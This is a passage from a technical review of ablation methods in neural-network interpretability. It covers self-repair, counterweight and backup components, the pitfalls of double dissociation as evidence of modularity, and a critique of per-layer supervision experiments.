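| Zero | −1.5 | +1.5 |

Only a dose of 0 removes the neuron's information about whether the statement is true. In this example, zero ablation more than reverses the signal on the true statement and makes it stronger than normal on the false one. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average if the reference set is balanced, but Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction for pairs with similar activations. Resampling from a balanced set gives a dose near +1 or −1, depending on the statement drawn. The same ablation method can therefore change the signal differently on each prompt.

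They then measured how later parts of the network responded to the dose. These parts, which they call directions, were mostly single neurons, along with some channels and combinations of channels in attention heads. To measure a direction's contribution, they replaced its activation with its activation on the partner statement, under the corresponding dose, and recorded how much of the preference for the right verdict disappeared. A positive contribution supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. Their proposed law is a straight line:

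E(dose) = own + gain × dose

The *own* term is the contribution at dose 0. At that dose the core neurons no longer distinguish true from false, so the contribution must depend on information that arrives by other routes. The *gain* is how strongly the direction responds to the core. A direction is a *counterweight* if its gain is negative, meaning it pushes against the core's signal, and a *relay* if its gain is positive, meaning it passes the signal on.

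One neuron in Qwen had an own value of −1.79 and a gain of −1.16, so its predicted contribution is −2.95 logits in the intact network (dose +1), −1.79 without the core's signal (dose 0) and −0.63 with the signal reversed (dose −1). Removing the signal thus produces 1.16 logits of apparent repair, even though the neuron pushes against the right verdict at all three doses.

Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. This ratio may not hold more generally, because Ahmad and colleagues selected directions that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "fake". Counterweights are also defined only by their gain, and some of the 52 still supported the right verdict overall in the intact network because their own term outweighed their opposition to the core.

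Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the response is smooth within that range, but not that it is linear, because a curve through the same three points predicted the new results better. The responses levelled off beyond −1.

Two further results suggest that the response is a property of the network rather than of the ablation. The response also occurred in versions of the models without instruction tuning. The gain tended to be larger for directions whose input weights were better aligned with the core's output, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, but this alignment predicted the directions' contributions in the intact network about equally well, so it is not specific evidence about the gain.

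Ahmad and colleagues audited three neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the neurons' response. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's figure of around 30%, because deleting an activation often shrinks the residual stream, while swapping it for another need not. Ahmad and colleagues say that their audit does not apply to deletion.

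### The same test on the backup heads

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Mary–John task in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Ten heads from the known circuit were in later layers, where the core could influence them. Seven of the ten followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues also list seven of the ten as backups, and five of those backups followed the law.

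One of the two heads that normally push against the right name had by far the largest gain, −0.89. The five backups had gains between −0.02 and −0.13. If the gains simply add up, that opposing head accounts for about 71% of the total response among the seven. This estimate is rough because the heads can influence one another. For example, the other opposing head's response was strongly curved until Ahmad and colleagues also controlled the first one, and nearly linear afterward.

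They conclude that the backup behaviour in this circuit is the release of a response already active in the intact model. This plausibly explains why the heads change, but it doesn't show that the heads lack a copy of the signal. Wang and colleagues chose as backups the heads that contributed to the right answer after the ablation, and a head that only stopped opposing that answer would contribute nothing to it.

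The law allows for backup components. If a component's own term is +1 and its gain is −1, it contributes nothing in the intact network and 1 once the core's signal is gone. One neuron in Mistral fits this pattern almost exactly, with an own term of +0.095 and a gain of −0.093. Its effect is small compared with the model's average margin of about 5.8 logits in favour of the right verdict.

The values of *own* that Ahmad and colleagues report suggest that such cases are rare in their sample. For 34 of the 52 counterweights, *own* is negative or rounds to zero, so these counterweights do not support the right verdict even after the core's signal is gone. It is positive for the other 18, but no more than 0.015 for 15 of them. The remaining three are all in Mistral. Two already contributed about 0.2 in the intact network, which makes them closer to duplicate signals, and the third is the neuron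 just described.

These results cover one factual task, measured at a single answer position, and one small circuit. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out components that are unresponsive in the intact network and become active only after an ablation. The results are strong evidence that counterweights cause some self-repair, but not that they cause all of it.

### Telling a counterweight from a backup

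The toy networks from the start of this section show which measurements separate the possibilities. The table gives the logit difference after each ablation, starting from 6, and the interaction between A and B:

| Role of B | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate signal | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Backup | 5.5 | 6 | 4 | +1.5 |
| Counterweight | 5.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | +1.5 |

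A positive interaction, even in logits, is therefore not enough to show that B is a backup. Ablating B alone is more informative, because it improves performance if B is a counterweight and has no effect if B is an idle backup. The clearest test is to ablate B after ablating A. Performance then falls by a further 1.5 logits if B is a backup, but does not change if B is a counterweight that became inactive when A was ablated.

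A real component can be partly a backup and partly released opposition. How much B contributes after A is removed measures the backup, and how much B opposed the right answer beforehand measures the released opposition. The Qwen neuron above would count entirely as released opposition, and the Mistral neuron almost entirely as a backup.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both processes in Pythia-410m. The experiment removed, one at a time, ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text. With each removal, the backup heads contributed more in total, and the heads that suppress copied tokens suppressed them less. By the tenth removal, almost none of this suppression remained.

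A second test removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads. The suppressing heads still suppressed less, but the backup heads hardly responded, although they had responded to full ablation. The suppressing heads therefore seem to react directly to the retrieval heads' output, while the backup heads seem to need some other change that full ablation causes. This is another way to distinguish the two kinds of head, at least in that model.

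Ablating a network's only source of a signal can do little damage if a counterweight was already cancelling most of that signal. The network would then look redundant, although no other component could replace the one removed. Likewise, a training method meant to suppress the Hydra effect might remove counterweights and leave the number of backups unchanged.

Counterweights alone also cannot explain why a network still gives the right answer. In the toy example, the answer stays correct because the rest of the network supplies 5.5 logits in its favour. That support may come from duplicate signals or from different kinds of evidence, and the self-repair score does not distinguish between them.

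### How training data might produce self-repair

McGrath and colleagues found it puzzling that a network would compensate for damage that never occurs in normal use. They speculated that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would reward robustness. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, propose instead that the structure of the training data causes self-repair.

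Text often contains several clues to the same fact. For example, several paragraphs of a story may each reveal its setting. Rohweder and colleagues argue that different components learn to use different clues. Each extra clue adds less to the prediction than the last, so a network that loses one component can still rely on the others.

They tested this by training small transformers on artificial sequences divided into segments. In the *hierarchical* data, one hidden variable applied to the whole sequence and another to each segment. The last token of each segment depended on both, so every segment held a clue to the sequence-wide variable. The *flat* data had similar surface statistics but no sequence-wide variable.

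Rohweder and colleagues zeroed each attention head and measured how much more strongly later layers then promoted the correct token. This compensation was clearly greater in the networks trained on hierarchical data, with an effect size of 1.82 at the end of training, and close to zero in the others. When they ablated whole layers, the difference was much weaker and was not significant after correction for multiple tests. They suggest that ablating a whole layer removes several related heads at once, and that the effects of removing them may partly cancel.

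A larger experiment compared two language models with the same architecture, one trained on text generated by a grammar with nested structure and the other on text in which each token depended only on the few before it. The first model developed a stronger Hydra effect than OLMo-1B, a model trained on natural language, and the second developed none. This comparison ablated only whole layers, the measure that had given the weaker result in the small networks.

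The experiments are good evidence that the structure of the data affects self-repair. The accompanying theory is less convincing as an account of real models, because one of its theorems states that, under certain assumptions, ablating a specialised component does not lower the correct token's expected logit. Both McGrath et al. and Rushing and Nanda found only partial compensation.

The score also rises whenever a later layer favours the right token more than it did before the ablation, either because it has begun to support that token or because it has stopped opposing it. Hierarchical data may therefore produce backups, components that normally oppose the right token, or both. Two networks with the same architecture could differ in self-repair solely because of their training data, and the difference would not show which network has more copies of a function.

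## Double dissociation and the ways it can mislead

When ablating a component impairs some tasks and spares others, the component may still contribute to the spared tasks, with redundancy or self-repair masking its role. Researchers therefore look for a *double dissociation*, in which ablating component A impairs task 1 and spares task 2, while ablating component B impairs task 2 and spares task 1. Neuropsychologists have long treated this pattern as the best evidence for separate functions. It rules out one common alternative to modularity, but a network whose tasks share their main components can still produce it.

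### Why two losses are stronger evidence than one

If an ablation makes a network fail only one of two tasks, this may show only that the failed task is more fragile. Suppose both tasks depend on the same component, and the network favours the right answer by 1 logit on task 1 and by 5 logits on task 2. An ablation that reduces both margins by 2 logits leaves −1 on task 1 and 3 on task 2, so the network fails task 1 but still passes task 2.

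Fragility cannot also explain the reverse pattern. To make task 2 fail while task 1 survives, an ablation would have to take more than 5 logits from task 2 and less than 1 from task 1. A double dissociation therefore shows that the two ablations affect the tasks in different proportions. Getting from there to modularity takes several more steps:

1. Ablating A impairs task 1 and spares task 2.
2. Ablating B impairs task 2 and spares task 1.
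3. If an ablation impairs a task, the component does part of the work for that task in the intact network.
4. If an ablation spares a task, the component does none of the work for that task in the intact network.
5. So A works only on task 1, and B works only on task 2.
6. The other components behind the two tasks are divided in the same way.
7. So the two tasks depend on separate parts of the network.

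The first two premises are measurements, and they need a test sensitive enough to detect a partial loss. The third fails when the replacement value causes the harm, as it did with zero ablation in the example of singular and plural sentences. The fourth fails in any network where another component can take over.

Two tasks can also show a perfect double dissociation when they share nearly all of their components. A network might process both tasks with the same 98 components and then use one small output component for each. Ablating either output component would disrupt its own task and leave the other intact.

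### A double dissociation between two shared components

Redundancy can produce a full double dissociation in a network of four components. C reads the numbers in a question and D writes the answer. E is a backup for C that works only on task 2, and F is a backup for D that works only on task 1. Task 1 needs C and either D or F, while task 2 needs D and either C or E. E and F stay idle as long as C and D work, so the intact network uses only C and D for both tasks.

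| Removed | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | works | works |
| C | fails | works |
| D | works | fails |
| E, F or both | works | works |
| C and E | fails | fails |
| D and F | fails | fails |

An experimenter who removes one component at a time would conclude that C is a module for task 1, that D is a module for task 2, and that the network does not use E or F. Only the conclusion about E and F is true of the intact network. Removing C and E together shows that the two tasks share C, because task 2 then fails, although it survives the loss of either component alone. In the terms used earlier, C and E have an interaction of +1 on task 2.

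If the experimenter removes E and F first, removing either C or D makes the network fail both tasks, and the double dissociation disappears. Two networks with identical C and D could therefore seem to differ in modularity only because one of them has backup components.

In practice, nobody knows in advance which component is E. A workable way to search for it is to ablate C and then remove the other components one at a time while the network does task 2. This takes one test per component instead of one per pair, but it would miss the sharing if the network had two spare readers.

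### Reading networks with two damaged pathways

The best-known counterexample comes from research on reading. Some people with brain damage read concrete words much better than abstract ones, and at least one, known as CAV, showed the opposite pattern. A natural explanation is that the brain has separate systems for the two kinds of word.

Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, studied artificial networks that reproduce such reading disorders. One network derives a word's pronunciation from its meaning. One set of connections leads from the letters through hidden units to units that represent meaning. A second set links the meaning units to *clean-up* units, which feed back and pull a rough pattern towards the meaning of a known word. *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, an earlier account of this work, represents abstract words with fewer semantic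 features than concrete ones.

In 1995, David Plaut used this network to argue for "double dissociation without modularity". Damage to the connections from the letters mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the clean-up connections mainly impaired concrete words. The two pathways are specialised, one for mapping letters to meanings and the other for correcting errors, but every word uses both. Concrete words benefit more from clean-up because they have more features for the clean-up units to work with, while abstract words depend more on an accurate first pass.

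Random damage to a single pathway could also produce either deficit. If lesions leave a network able to read half of each kind of word, and the test has 40 words of each kind, then about five lesioned networks in a thousand will score at least 30 percentage points higher on concrete words by chance, and about five others will score at least that much higher on abstract words. Anyone who searches many lesions for the clearest cases will therefore find a double dissociation, so the selected lesions should be retested on new words.

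John Bullinaria and Nick Chater argued at about the same time that networks without separate pathways produce only single dissociations if they are large enough that no single unit matters much. In their simulations, regular patterns survived damage better than irregular ones, and never the reverse. If they are right, Plaut's result depends on his network having two pathways with different roles. A double dissociation would then be evidence that a network is divided in some way, but not necessarily by task.

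Chater still concluded that double dissociation is not, in general, a reliable guide to cognitive structure, and that researchers must judge each link between a deficit and a structure on its merits. Defenders of the method reply that neuropsychologists never needed a special rule of inference, because they can weigh a double dissociation like any other evidence. On both views, a double dissociation can count against a specific alternative explanation, such as that damage disrupts one task more easily than the other.

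The timing of the test matters too. Welbourne and Lambon Ralph damaged a network that reads single words and then retrained it. Immediately after the damage, the effect of word frequency differed only slightly between words with typical and untypical pronunciations. Retraining turned this small difference into a strong dissociation. Patients are usually tested after some recovery, so part of their dissociation may come from relearning. Ablation studies of neural networks can avoid this problem by testing before any further training.

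### Video games on a damaged chip

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied lesion methods to a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. For each removal, they checked whether the chip could still run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were necessary for some games but not others.

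Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a pair of them could meet the definition of a double dissociation. But no transistor is specialised for a particular game. Each carries out a small step of arithmetic or logic that some games use and others don't. Jonas and Kording call the apparent specialisation misleading and doubt that it would extend to other games.

This failure can occur without backups. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs may do nothing essential for Space Invaders, and the mistake is to name its function after the game. Better tasks would help, such as short programs that each use a single machine instruction. A chip is a poor model of a trained network in one respect, because it executes exact instructions and a single fault can stop everything. But the naming problem still applies to language models, because their benchmarks also combine many smaller operations.

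### Forty-six tasks in six language models

The broadest evidence for double dissociation in language models comes from Han, Andreas and colleagues' *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists have linked each domain to a different network in the human brain.

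Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail that changes the answer, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For every feed-forward neuron, Han and colleagues estimated how much it contributes to the difference:

Score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the neuron affects the preference for the right answer. They selected the top 0.1% of neurons with positive scores for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 per model. They then applied counterfactual ablation to one task's neurons while the model performed a different task, taking the replacement values from the alternative version of each prompt.

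Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The next table lists the losses by domain, along with the mean-ablation results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Six models: loss in same domain | Six models: loss in other domains | Mean ablation, Qwen: same domain | Mean ablation, Qwen: other domains |
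|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The dissociation between language and formal reasoning is large in both directions, but the one for social reasoning is weak. In the six-model average, the difference between domains for social reasoning was not statistically significant, and ablating other domains' neurons lowered scores on social tasks by 3.7 points, almost half as much as ablating social neurons did.

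The size of the main effect depends on the replacement value, because counterfactual ablation also adds evidence for the wrong answer. In Qwen, counterfactual ablation lowered accuracy on formal reasoning by 32.9 points, compared with 8.0 for mean ablation. Giving the selected neurons counterfactual values therefore hurts accuracy much more than removing their information does, which suggests that many other neurons also support the right answer within each domain.

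Counterfactual ablation could also understate the off-target effect, because it misses neurons that respond identically to both prompts. Mean and zero ablation do not have this flaw, and in Qwen they also left other domains almost intact, with losses of at most 0.7 points. The flaw therefore does not explain the dissociation in that model.

A neuron might still contribute to both arithmetic and physical reasoning if other neurons can compensate for its loss only in physical reasoning. Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their top neurons, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains, but this may not be independent evidence against such hidden backups. The score used to rank neurons can miss the same neurons that ablation misses. If C and E can each saturate the signal that task 2 needs, a small change in C has no effect on task 2, so C's gradient for that task is zero and C does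 not appear among the task's top neurons.

Larger ablations cause wider damage. When Han and colleagues increased the share of neurons ablated in Qwen from the top 0.05% to the top 5%, the loss within a domain rose from 15.0 to 43.0 points and the loss in other domains rose from 1.2 to 16.6, so the ratio fell from 12.9 to 2.6. This could mean that lower-ranked neurons do more general work, or that the larger sets include both shared neurons and their backups. Ablating two domains' neurons together and testing a third domain would help distinguish these explanations, especially if damage were measured in logits. Han and colleagues do not report such a test.

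Their controls instead test whether the prompts themselves create the pattern. They ran the same selection on GPT-2 small, which does well on the language tasks but scores far below chance on the three kinds of reasoning because it usually ranks the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair. The overlap between its selected neurons separated language from reasoning but did not separate the reasoning domains from one another, so the selection method does not automatically produce four clusters. This comparison used overlap and not ablation, so it provides no evidence about backups. It also cannot show that GPT-2 organises reasoning less modularly, because GPT-2 can hardly do the reasoning.

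Similar wording explains only part of the overlap. When Han and colleagues grouped tasks by shared neurons, the groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Grouping tasks by the similarity of their prompts' meanings scored 0.39. But some tasks within a domain are nearly identical, such as addition in digits and addition in words, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a template. The average loss within a domain therefore partly reflects the effect of ablating one task's neurons on a close variant of that task.

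### Subspaces that dissociate when neurons do not

Han and colleagues found specialised neurons, but a network can also separate two tasks without them. Suppose task 1 needs a signal a, task 2 needs a signal b, and two neurons have activations a + b and a − b. Removing either neuron corrupts both signals. But half the sum of the activations is a, and half their difference is b. An experimenter who ablates one of these combinations can therefore remove one signal and leave the other intact.

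Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such combinations in recurrent networks of 256 units, each trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. In the Anti task, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the DM1 task, it must report the stronger of two stimuli. For this pair, they compared three ways to divide the network's activity into a part for each task and a remainder. The first assigns individual neurons to the parts. The second can rotate the activity before dividing it, and the third can apply any invertible linear transformation, which can also stretch the activity and change the angles between directions.

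They trained each division so that a simple readout could perform each task from its own part. They then set one part to zero at every time step, let the network continue, and tested it on new trials. Their score is:

Index = smaller on-target loss − larger off-target loss, or 0 if this is negative

For example, in networks that judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion from 87.2% to 50.8% and on colour from 87.2% to 83.6%. Ablating the colour subspace lowered accuracy on colour to 55.8% and on motion to 84.6%. The smaller on-target loss is 31.4 points and the larger off-target loss is 3.6, which gives an index of about 0.28.

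For Anti and DM1, the result depended on the units' activation function, which is tanh (limited to values between −1 and 1) or softplus (never negative, with no upper limit):

| Activation function | Neurons | Rotated subspaces | Linearly transformed subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

At the level of neurons, the softplus network looks modular and the tanh network does not. Searching for the best assignment of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08. Most of the difference between the networks disappears with linearly transformed subspaces. A comparison between two networks can therefore reflect how their functions line up with individual neurons rather than how separable the functions are.

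A flexible search might find separable parts in any network, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In the motion and colour networks, the learned transformations scored 0.261 on average. Random transformations that stretched the activity by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and transformations trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. The search also failed on two overlapping tasks, DM1 and a version of it with a delay, where scores never exceeded 0.052 even with the most favourable settings. These results are good evidence that the search does not create the dissociation by itself.

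They do not rule out hidden backups, which could lie in the remainder. Ablating the remainder in the motion and colour networks lowered accuracy to about 72% on both tasks, so these networks are only partly modular. Saha and colleagues describe the remainder's information as shared or redundant. The motion subspace might therefore contribute to colour judgements while the remainder compensates for its loss, as E does for C. Ablating the motion subspace and the remainder together would test this. If the effects of the two ablations on colour add, accuracy should fall from 87.2% to about 68%. A much larger fall would suggest a backup.

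Saha and colleagues also report separate subspaces for content and style in image models, and for syntax and meaning in language models. They tested these by checking which images or sentences produce similar activity in each subspace. This shows that the information is separable, but without an ablation it does not show that the networks use it separately.

### Several sufficient circuits for one task

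Researchers often compare tasks by finding one sufficient circuit for each and measuring how much the circuits overlap. The measured overlap may depend on which circuits they happen to find. In a network with components C, D, E and F, for example, either {C, D} or {C, F} might be enough for task 1, and either {C, D} or {D, E} for task 2. An experimenter who finds {C, D} for both tasks will report complete overlap, while one who finds {C, F} and {D, E} in the same network will report none.

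Even tiny networks can have many such alternatives. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that gave the right answer on every input. They also tested two candidate algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to the network's neurons so that intervening on a step had exactly the same effect as intervening on its matching neurons.

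These 85 circuits can share many connections, so they are not 85 independent backups. But a network may have other working circuits besides the one found, so finding different circuits for two tasks does not show that the tasks need different ones.

### The same computation in two places

A double dissociation can be genuine and still not reflect two different functions. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (2020), Róbert Csordás, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers. They then froze the weights and, for each sum, trained a mask that switched off as many weights as possible while keeping that sum correct. The networks mostly used different weights for the two sums, although they could have learned addition once and used it for both.

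If a network uses a separate set of weights to add each of two pairs of numbers, ablating either set would impair one sum and spare the other. This would produce a double dissociation between tasks, even though both sets do the same job on different inputs. A network that reused one adder would lose both sums after a single ablation and seem less modular, although its design is more efficient.

A *swap test* asks whether one part can do the other's job. With two adders, A for the first pair and B for the second, the experimenter:

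1. ablates B, so that the second sum fails;
2. gives A the second pair of numbers as its input;
3. sends A's output to the components that normally read B's;
4. measures whether the second sum recovers.

If A does B's job when given B's input, the two perform the same function, and the double dissociation reflects only where their inputs come from. This doesn't show that A is a backup for B, because the experimenter rerouted the input and the network may be unable to do so itself. Rushing and Nanda ran a test of this kind on the backup heads in GPT-2, which copied names when they received the name movers' usual input.

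A failed swap is harder to interpret. A and B might both add but represent numbers differently, so the later components could not use A's output. The experimenter can train a translator between the two formats, but a powerful translator could learn to add by itself. The translator should therefore be simple, such as a linear map, and it should fail when the experimenter replaces A with a random component.

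### Phantom specialisation

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, applied related tests to circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a token that had followed the same five-token sequence earlier in the prompt. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed condition. An automated search found each circuit by removing connections whose ablation hardly changed the output. Three runs per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

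The circuits looked specialised. In every model, circuits from the same frequency band shared more connections than circuits from different bands. Removing any one of the 75 circuits also reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero, so each passed the usual test of necessity.

But circuits from two runs on the same band already differed almost as much as circuits from different bands. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found in only one band. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that band with the gain on the others:

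Transfer efficiency = average gain on other conditions / gain on the connections' own condition

An efficiency near 1 means that the connections help on every band, and one near 0 means that they help only on the band where the search found them. In the largest model, connections specific to one band raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and 73.3 points on the others, for an efficiency of 0.97. The lowest efficiency was 0.81, in the smallest model. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term *phantom specialisation* for this mismatch, in which circuits differ in structure but show no reliable difference in function.

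They checked that their method could detect real specialisation by training small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicates whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or give an answer memorised in training. Six models showed a double dissociation: ablating attention heads impaired copying but spared memory, while ablating feed-forward layers did the reverse. The table compares these six models with the largest Pythia model. Overlap is the number of connections found in both circuits divided by the number found in at least one.

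| Conditions compared | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token frequencies, Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.97 |
| Copying and memory, six small models | 0.789 | 0.211 | −0.06 |

The control relies on a double dissociation to show that the routes are separate, so hidden backups could in principle affect it too. The task makes this less likely, because the right answer appears in the prompt under only one of the two rules. The lack of transfer between the rules, which comes from a different kind of test, also supports the double dissociation.

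In another experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the activity at the end of one prompt with activity from a prompt in another frequency band. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The experiment swapped representations rather than components, and the swap worked best in late layers, such as the 23rd of 24 in one model, where the activity may already contain the answer. The result shows that the last layers read the answer the same way for common and rare tokens, but earlier layers might still compute it differently.

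The different circuits might be alternative routes within the model, or they might only reflect different choices by the search. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that ablating several circuits together would be the decisive test for independent routes. Their single ablations already make it unlikely that a complete second route lies outside any one circuit, because the model should then still copy after losing that circuit. Instead, accuracy fell to 0% in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others. Any alternative routes therefore probably share essential connections, with redundancy only in the parts around them.

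## The argument from comparing two differently trained networks

Researchers can also train two networks differently, ablate the same part of each, and treat the difference in damage as evidence that one training method produces more modularity. In *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, Kerce (2026) makes this argument for a method that scores a network's predictions at every layer. The experiment is small, but a larger one would have to meet the same conditions.

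### Two networks with different training losses

Both networks are transformers with six layers, numbered 0 to 5, and six attention heads per layer. Kerce trained them on the same grade-school teaching texts with the same settings. They share two unusual features, a frozen token stream and gated heads.

The *frozen token stream* comes from splitting the residual stream x into two parts. The token stream x_t holds the token's original vector and never changes. The context stream x_e starts at zero, and every layer adds its output to it:

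x = x_t + x_e

new x_e = x_e + attention output + feed-forward output

The split is meant to keep a token's identity separate from what the network infers from context, which should leave fewer places for backups to form. But in Kerce's equations every layer reads the sum x, and adding x_t to both sides of the second equation gives the update rule of an ordinary residual stream, so the split as written there changes only the notation. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) describes a stricter design that does restrict the network, because heads can copy information only from the token stream.

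*Gated heads* multiply their output by a gate g between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the vector at the current position. A gate near 0 switches the head off at that position, and a gate near 1 leaves its output unchanged.

Only one of the two networks has *per-layer supervision*. In ordinary training, the loss depends only on the prediction after the last layer. With per-layer supervision, the final matrix also turns the stream after each earlier layer into a prediction, and the training loss is:

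Total loss = loss₅ + 0.1 × Σ [(ℓ + 1)/6] × loss_ℓ, for ℓ = 0 to 4

Here loss_ℓ is the log loss of the prediction after layer ℓ. The weights on the earlier predictions rise from 0.017 to 0.083 and add up to 0.25, a fifth of the total weight. The control network is trained on only the first term.

### The evidence for exposed modularity

Kerce zeroed pairs of heads in the last layer and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The *entity heads*, 5.4 and 5.5, attend to mentions of people and things. The *anchor heads*, 5.2 and 5.3, attend to syntactic landmarks. The three tasks were reproducing a word's capitalisation, matching a pronoun to someone's gender, and solving Winograd schemas, in which the meaning of a pronoun depends on general knowledge.

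| Task | Cases | Heads ablated | Supervised | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | 8 | Entity | −11.4% | −2.1% | 5.4 |
| Gender | 16 | Anchor | −2.0% | −0.3% | 6.7 |
| Winograd | 50 | Entity | +1.15% | +0.05% | 23 |

Kerce concludes that ordinary training hides modularity behind redundancy. In the control network, other components compensate for the ablated heads (the Hydra effect). Per-layer supervision trains each layer to improve the prediction itself instead of leaving errors for later layers to correct, so fewer backups develop and the role of each head becomes visible.

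Three other results support this reading. In the supervised network, the entity heads affect capitalisation far more than gender, and Kerce reports the reverse for the anchor heads. In the control, the entity heads affect gender more than capitalisation. Scaling the entity heads' attention from 0 to 1.5 times its normal strength changed capitalisation smoothly, over a range 4.3 times as wide in the supervised network as in the control. The effects on individual Winograd sentences had a standard deviation of 6.32 points in the supervised network and 0.63 in the control. A single change in training would explain why the heads in the supervised network matter more, are more selective and are easier to use for control.

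The argument depends on five premises:

1. The training loss is the only relevant difference between the networks.
2. The ablated heads in one network correspond to those in the other.
3. The ablation is equally strong in both networks.
4. Backups explain the small effects in the control.
5. Greater sensitivity to ablation means that different functions depend on more separate components.

### The size of the effects

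The 95% confidence interval for the average Winograd effect runs from −0.38 to 3.12 points in the supervised network and from −0.12 to 0.23 in the control. Both intervals include zero, so the ratio of 23 compares two effects that may not exist. Both averages are also positive, so ablation made the correct answer slightly more likely on average. The difference in spread is more convincing, but the control's effects would also cluster around zero if that network did not use these heads for the task.

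Kerce gives no confidence intervals for the other two tasks. There are eight capitalisation cases, so a fall of 91 points in one and no change in the others would produce an average of −11.4%. The steering result adds little independent evidence, because scaling the heads to zero is the same as ablating them.

A heat map in the same paper gives different figures for capitalisation:

| Heads ablated | Network | Capitalisation | Gender | Winograd |
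|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Supervised | −2.7% | −0.2% | +1.1% |
| Entity | Control | −0.7% | −3.3% | 0.0% |
| Anchor | Supervised | – | −2.0% | +0.3% |
| Anchor | Control | – | −0.3% | +0.3% |

The capitalisation effect in the supervised network is −11.4% in the main results but −2.7% here, and the ratio between the networks falls from 5.4 to 3.9. The −11.4% may be a relative change and the −2.7% a change in percentage points, which would fit starting probabilities of about 24% in the supervised network and 33% in the control. But the gender figures are identical in both places, so the main results would then mix two measures.

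The heat map also seems to lack the effect of the anchor heads on capitalisation. Without that number, half of the double dissociation has no evidence.

Ablating the entity heads in the control causes the largest loss in the heat map, a 3.3% fall on the gender task, which the main results do not pair with these heads. Ignoring signs, the effects of ablating these heads add up to 4.0 points across the three tasks in each network, so the control is not robust to ablation in general.

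### Other effects of the training loss

The loss is the only planned difference between the networks, but two networks trained with the same loss can turn out differently. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (*The Butterfly Effect*, 2025) trained pairs of image classifiers from the same starting weights on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to make the two networks diverge. Networks with weights partway between the two final sets performed much worse than either trained network, which indicates that training had reached two distinct solutions. Kerce describes no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the ablation effects would vary between two supervised networks or two controls.

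Per-layer supervision also makes more predictions settle early, in addition to changing the number of backups. In the supervised network, 26% of predictions settled on their final answer in the first two layers, compared with 5% in the control. This could even be a sign of more redundancy, since someone could read those answers from layer 1 and skip the remaining layers.

Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, tested a related form of training on 12-layer transformers. The training pushed the state at every layer towards the directions that the final matrix uses, as a prediction loss at every layer also does. Three standard measures of language performance stayed within the normal range, but the effective number of dimensions in the earlier phase of the computation fell from about 25 to 14. This measure is the number of equally active directions that would produce the same pattern of variance.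 Two networks can therefore perform equally well but differ greatly inside, and these differences could change the effect of an ablation even if the backups are the same.

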